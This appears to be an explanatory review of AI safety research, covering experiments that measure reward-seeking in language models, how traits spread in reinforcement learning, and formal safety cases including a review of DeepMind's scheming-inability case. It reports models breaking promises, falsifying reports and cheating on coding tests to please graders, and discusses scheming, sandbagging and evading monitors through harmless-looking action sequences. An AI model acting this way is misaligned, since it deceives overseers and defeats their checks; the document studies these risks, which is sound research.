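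Humans show that strong selection for one result can produce minds that want something else. This example refutes the claim that this never happens, but it doesn't show how often it does. Dog breeders selected for friendliness and mostly got friendly dogs, and the argument includes no rule for deciding whether an AI is more like humans or dogs in this respect.

The next step is to identify what caused the mismatch and check whether AI training has the same cause. Our ancestors had no concept of genes, so evolution could not have made them want to spread their genes as such. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it is trained to be helpful, so that cause is largely absent. However, its training text also covers how developers score AI models, and it may learn to aim for the score.

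Carlsmith is similarly cautious about another common analogy, that more intelligent machines might have power over humans just as humans have power over chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. He calls this "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

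### Testing whether a model seeks reward

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaced Carlsmith's premises with more specific claims that researchers could look for evidence about. One was that some AI systems would know whether they were in training or in use. Researchers have since become able to measure a related claim, that training can teach a model to seek reward. Turner had argued that a trained model need not seek reward. A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that doesn't, as long as the *grader* (the automatic process that scores their answers) rewards what the developers want.

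Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They implanted each belief by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the belief was true. They did this rather than state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

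The researchers had to change the model's beliefs about both the grader and users. Python has two common ways to build a list, a loop and a shorter form called a comprehension. If a model learns only that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to use them, it may have concluded that users like them too. So the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and taught another copy the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's preference, their beliefs about what users want can't explain the choice.

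The researchers first tried this on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with.

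They then tested four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three matters of coding style and two directions. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results changed much less in contests that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

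In a test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The researchers taught some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
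|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test might have made it look safer. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

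Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another group's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. On one matter of style, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the methods of cheating, so the models had probably learned something more general than those methods.

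All this assumes that the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that it didn't adopt the beliefs. This makes one failed replication hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

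It also doesn't settle the argument about scheming. A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or to avoid being changed so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is monitoring them.

### How a trait spreads in training

Measuring a trait at four checkpoints can show that it became more common, but not why. To find out why, researchers can use *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring training pressures by Teun van der Weij and colleagues that Apollo Research published in December 2026. They first need to define the trait precisely enough to tell which answers show it.

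The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for one such pressure, taken from population genetics. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage. If a fraction π of answers show some behaviour, and their average advantage is *Ā*, then

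d(ln π)/d*t* = *cĀ*

where *t* counts batches of training and *c* is a constant that depends on the training method. The equation also predicts how fast the average reward *R* rises. An answer with reward *r* gains share at a rate of *c*(*r* − *R*)/σ, so *R* rises at *c* times the average of *r*(*r* − *R*)/σ. That average is σ²/σ, or just σ, so *R* rises at a rate of *c*σ. Once all the answers score the same, σ is zero and learning stops.

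Beam's developers estimated *c* from one training run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative, but it could change dramatically. They predicted the changes more accurately by combining the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the scoring rule. The same arithmetic describes the spread of antibiotic resistance in bacteria. If each batch multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.02, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after about 232 batches. A behaviour 100 times rarer, starting in 0.01% of answers, takes about twice as long, or 465 batches.

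The starting frequency replaces the measure missing from the counting argument, and researchers can estimate it by sampling a model's answers. If schemers and honest models receive the same rewards, this kind of selection favours neither, so their relative frequency doesn't change. Behaviours that never appear in any sample remain a problem, because researchers can't use the equation to work out how common they are.

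Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In it, enough variety can make reward-seeking prevail however rare it is at the start, and the variety needed, plotted against that initial rarity on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line.

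An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose training lasts 1,000 batches, and each batch in which a strategy is useful increases its weight by 1%. Suppose also that a general habit of seeking reward starts out 1,000 times rarer than a trick that works on only one kind of task. If training includes only that kind of task, both grow about 21,000-fold, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer at the end. With ten kinds of task, the trick is useful in only 100 batches and grows 2.7-fold, while reward-seeking still grows 21,000-fold and ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

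But variety favours every general skill, not just reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many kinds of task but isn't reward-seeking. Whether varied training makes a model better at reasoning or at flattering graders depends on how common each strategy is at first and how much reward it earns. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and then give both Højmark and colleagues' test. If the copy with more varied training followed the grader no more than the other, the prediction would have failed for that model.

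## How formal a safety case should be

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system has to weigh proofs, test results, estimates and plain-language arguments together. Engineers in defence, nuclear power and railway signalling do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010), safety cases came into use after investigations into several disasters found fault with the traditional approach, in which engineers follow a published standard. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and face an old dispute about how much formal logic a safety case needs.

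### A safety case for one assistant

Suppose a company wants to give its staff a coding assistant, with a gatekeeper that checks every command that would change the disk. The top claim might be that, on the company's laptops, the assistant destroys a file its user wanted to keep in fewer than one session in 10,000. Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
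|---|---|---|
| The assistant can change the disk only through the gatekeeper | The laptops' permission settings, and a week in which hired attackers failed to get round them | The attackers knew the system well and tried every route they thought an assistant might find |
| The gatekeeper lets the assistant destroy a file only if the user has approved it | A machine-checked proof | The proof is about the installed version, and its model of the disk includes overwriting and junctions |
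| Users approve the destruction of a file they want to keep in fewer than one session in 10,000 | 30,000 trial sessions without such a mistake | The trial resembled the company's normal work, and users would have noticed a missing file |

The last column contains *warrants*, the reasons something supports a claim. The step from the three sub-claims to the top claim needs a warrant too. The assistant can destroy a file only through the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper requires approval, so the assistant can destroy a file the user wants only if the user approves this by mistake. This step is a deduction, but the steps from evidence to sub-claims are less certain. The attackers may have missed a route, and by the rule of three, 30,000 clean sessions support the sub-claim about users with only 95% confidence.

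Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that would undermine a safety case. For example, an AI assistant might be able to start a backup program that has its own access to the disk. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Logic that a machine can check

Rushby, who works on formal verification, doubted that people could reliably check the logic of a real system's safety case, because such cases are very large. He asked how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice if someone slightly altered a sound case so that the conclusion no longer followed.

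His proposal was to write the logical skeleton of the case in a language that an automatic theorem prover can check. For the coding assistant, part of the skeleton might look like this, where *H* is the set of hazards:

- If *good*(hazard report), then *H* = {deleting, overwriting, following a junction}.
- If *good*(proof report), then the system handles deleting, overwriting and following a junction.
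- If the system handles every hazard in *H*, then the system is safe.

The word *good* stands for a human judgement, because the prover can't read the reports. Reviewers who are satisfied with the hazard report add *good*(hazard report) to the list of axioms. Once they have accepted both reports, the prover derives that the system is safe and lists the judgements behind that conclusion. Reviewers can also remove a judgement and see whether the conclusion still follows. Rushby formalised a published example with three hazards in this way, and the verification system PVS could check it in seconds.

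If the hazard report omits the command that formats the whole disk, the theorem prover will still find the system safe. Rushby accepted that finding hazards depends on human judgement, and he wanted automation to give experts more time for it. Theorem provers had repeatedly exposed flaws in arguments he had considered "cast iron", but he did not know whether bad logic was a threat in real safety cases. He called experiments on the benefits of formalisation the most important task for the future.

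### Whether bad logic is the problem

Five years later, Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety or security arguments, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. Graydon also showed how a bad argument can pass a formal check. A program given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers will derive that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it has one symbol for both kinds of bank. The word "approved" could cause the same problem in the assistant's safety case. In the proof it might mean that the user clicked a button, and in the trial that the user understood what would happen.

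A flaw is *formal* if one can still find it after replacing the words with meaningless symbols, and a prover can find only flaws of this kind. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues reported 45 flaws of seven kinds in three real safety arguments. Graydon judged none of the seven kinds strictly formal. The most common flaw was giving reasons that didn't suit the claim (16 instances), followed by ambiguous or otherwise misleading language (ten). A prover doesn't prevent such mistakes. For example, an author can write a rule that code meets its deadlines if colleagues have reviewed it and it has passed its unit tests. The prover will apply the rule, although neither condition shows that the code is fast enough.

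These counts are good evidence of which mistakes readers notice, but weaker evidence that logical mistakes are rare, because readers may have overlooked the subtle ones that a prover would catch. Two reviewers of these arguments each missed some flaws that the other found. Graydon pointed out that nobody knew how often reviewers miss formal flaws in particular.

Formal logic also makes a safety case harder to read. Operators, managers and mechanical engineers consult the case for as long as the system is in use, and many of them never learned formal logic. If they misunderstand the case and make an unsafe change, formalisation could cause more harm than it prevents. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby agrees that a case must help people grasp, explore and challenge its argument, but he also says its reasoning should approach the standard of mathematical proof.

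Graydon proposed experiments to compare the benefits of formal arguments with their drawbacks. In one, some volunteers would check an argument for informal flaws only, and others would check it for both formal and informal flaws. The difference in time would show how much work a prover could save, and the formal flaws that people missed would show how much safer a prover could make the result. Another experiment would measure how quickly and how well people from different professions understood formal and informal versions of the same argument. AI can now do much of the work of translating an argument into logic, which reduces one of the drawbacks Graydon listed, but people still have to check the translation.

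### Proving only the common steps

In 2020, some software researchers proposed formalising several common ways of splitting a claim into sub-claims, rather than a whole safety case. They consider it unrealistic to formalise the whole case, because people would find the result too complicated to write or understand. But they also worry that reviewers of an informal case may overlook a missing sub-claim. They proved the conditions under which the sub-claims in each split logically imply the original claim, and turned the results into templates for writing safety cases.

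Suppose an author wants to show that the assistant destroys no file without approval, and argues separately about files in the project folder and files in the user's documents folder. If *F* is the set of all files on the disk and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two groups, the overall claim follows deductively from the two separate claims when *F* is contained in *F*₁ ∪ *F*₂. Someone has to prove this rule only once. Every author who uses the template must then state, as a further sub-claim, that each file on the disk is in one of the groups. A reader without training in logic can see that this sub-claim is false if there is a photograph on the desktop.

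This seems a better use of formality than translating the whole case, because the template replaces a vague worry about completeness with a question an ordinary reader can answer. The template doesn't help with ambiguous words, and a reader who knows nothing about junctions may wrongly accept that the list of files is complete.

### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. The interviewees' most common methods for gaining confidence in a case were review by colleagues, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The obstacles they named were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The researchers recruited people they already knew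 professionally, so the interviews don't show how common each method is across industry. The study also didn't measure whether the methods work.

The practitioners preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. A typical numerical method assigns a probability to each piece of evidence and then calculates one for the top claim, a more elaborate version of multiplying the probabilities of premises. Graydon and Holloway, a colleague at NASA, examined 12 proposals for such methods, according to Rushby (2017), and tried to reproduce the inventors' published worked examples. Diemert and colleagues report that the pair had little success or found the results implausible.

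A simpler measure is the share of defeaters that the author has answered. If the assistant's case has six defeaters and the author has answered five, the score is 5 out of 6, whether the remaining one concerns a minor setting or a way round the gatekeeper. The author can also raise the score to 14 out of 15 by adding nine trivial defeaters and answering them.

Researchers disagree about whether answering a defeater should raise confidence. Some think it only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. This view suits a proof, which is no more valid after someone has answered a mistaken objection. Others think the author deserves some credit for having looked for the problem and dealt with it. That suits the laptops' permission settings better, because an attack that could have succeeded and didn't is new evidence.

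### DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, so it did not have to show that the model's goals were good. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both "top human-level stealth" and a basic awareness of its own situation.
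2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If *H* means that the model causes severe harm by scheming, *S* that it has the necessary stealth, and *A* that it has the necessary awareness, the premises are "if *H*, then *S* and *A*" and "not both *S* and *A*". It follows that *H* is false. A theorem prover could easily verify this inference, so any fault must be in the premises, the evidence for them, or the meaning of the terms.

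DeepMind supported the claim about stealth by comparing AI with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind used tests of the model's behaviour to support the claim that it lacked at least one of the abilities.

### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, who also took part in the review. In Rushby's (2024) summary of the method, each step of the argument joins a claim to one or more sub-claims and usually includes a side-claim,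 which can serve as the warrant.

The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then looked for defeaters to every step, listed ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, arguments that DeepMind's evidence did not justify its conclusion. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or intended it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.

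The reviewers' simplest finding was that the top-level claim was broader than the argument. The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. A misaligned model might also do harm openly, or through a badly learned goal with no plan to deceive. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, expecting human oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind, but the argument didn't establish that. With Rushby's approach, a prover would catch the gap if the author used separate symbols, *G* for severe harm of any kind and *H* for severe harm through scheming, because "not *H*" doesn't imply "not *G*". However, an author who used separate symbols would probably have noticed the problem already.

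Several important terms also had no exact definition. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. "AI model" could mean the network alone or the network together with its tools, memory and monitors.

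DeepMind could have fixed these faults by writing exact definitions. That would not have made the claim true, and it might have made the claim harder to defend. For example, if "AI model" is defined to include tools and memory, tests of the network alone leave much of the system untested.

### Faults that need knowledge of the system

No definition could show whether human oversight works. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument and offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes,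 and the firm lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. Both show that one bad change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, though they were accidents and so don't show how well oversight stops deliberate sabotage. An AI that wanted to cause such damage might need to hide its intentions only until somebody accepted the change. Judging how likely that is would require knowing who checks the model's work at Google, how much of it they check and how quickly they can stop it.

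The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both abilities. They noted that a prompt could tell the model about its situation, and that a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to a harmful one that no monitor flags. They therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. This is an objection to the premise that severe harm requires both, since if that premise is true, lacking either one is enough to rule out severe harm.

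Other steps had no warrant. DeepMind attached test results directly to its claims, without arguing that the tests measured the abilities a model would need in real use. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They considered expressing this support as probabilities but decided that these would be too subjective. Two of them found that estimating probabilities helped them think through the evidence, though the estimates were of little direct use.

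DeepMind had raised many of the remaining defeaters itself. For instance, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, or work too fast for its overseers to keep up. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Listing doubts is useful, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much each doubt matters.

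The formal method's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find important problems, but they had already noted many of these as doubts on their first reading, a week after studying the method. No second team reviewed the same case without the method. The review is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a safety case, but much weaker evidence that they need a special notation to do so.

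### What the reviewers recommend

The reviewers want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, who will use that system and what would make the case invalid. Developers should also identify the weakest parts of the argument, estimate the risk from each doubt they leave open and justify accepting that risk. Where possible, trusted reviewers should be able to run the tests themselves and inspect logs, under confidentiality if necessary. The organisation should be the case's author, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise named colleagues and to be criticised themselves.

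They also want the amount of rigour to match the possible harm, as it does in aviation. By Rushby's count, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software three levels lower. But one round of comments in the DeepMind review took about four person-months, and developers may want an answer much sooner. The reviewers acknowledge this pressure and leave open whether a faster review could work.

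### Where proof fits among the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families: formal methods, empirical results, studies of a system's mechanisms, comparisons, expert judgement, data from real use and evidence from models of the system. Engineers in aerospace or nuclear power can often prove that a component meets an exact specification, but AI developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training it and often have no agreed right answer to test against. In that case, they may argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. DeepMind's safety case relied almost entirely on behavioural tests.

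The reviewers give about one in a billion as a typical target failure rate where a failure could be catastrophic. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion trials without a failure. In 2010 Rushby put the lowest failure rate that random testing can demonstrate in practice at about one in 10,000 uses.

A proof can help to close this gap for ordinary software. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, describes a way to combine confidence that a program has no faults with a modest record of use without failures. Suppose the evidence for the gatekeeper, including the proof, makes engineers 90% confident that it has no faults and will never fail. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability *p* at each use. Let *u* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty gatekeeper survives *n* uses. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance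 of at least one failure in the next *n* is

0.1*u*(1 − *u*)/(0.9 + 0.1*u*)

This is never more than about 2.6%, whatever the value of *p*. Without any confidence that the gatekeeper is free of faults, the formula becomes 1 − *u*, which can be close to 100%. The calculation assumes that the program and the way people use it stay the same. Even if they do, the calculation is of little use for a language model, because nobody has good grounds for being 90% confident that a large neural network has no faults.

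### Whether the person who decides understands the case

A company could now ask an AI to write its whole safety case and get a coherent document that nobody there understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that this can no longer be safely assumed. In August 2026 they proposed assessing the understanding of the person who makes the safety decision.

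Under their proposal, decision-makers would sign a statement that they understand the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and why they framed it as they did. They would support this by showing that they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise their view. They would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, a manager responsible for the coding assistant might have to predict the effect of installing a backup program with its own access to the disk. A manager who understood the safety case would see that the assistant might now be able to bypass the gatekeeper, even though the proof about the gatekeeper was still correct.

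Under the proposal, people also identify the simplifications in an argument and judge whether each is true enough for the decision. Treating the 30,000 trial sessions as independent is one such simplification, and it would be far from true if two people had run them all.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its robots, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and even the decision. They have devised tests for decision-makers but have not given them to anyone, so they cannot yet say whether people who pass would make safer decisions.
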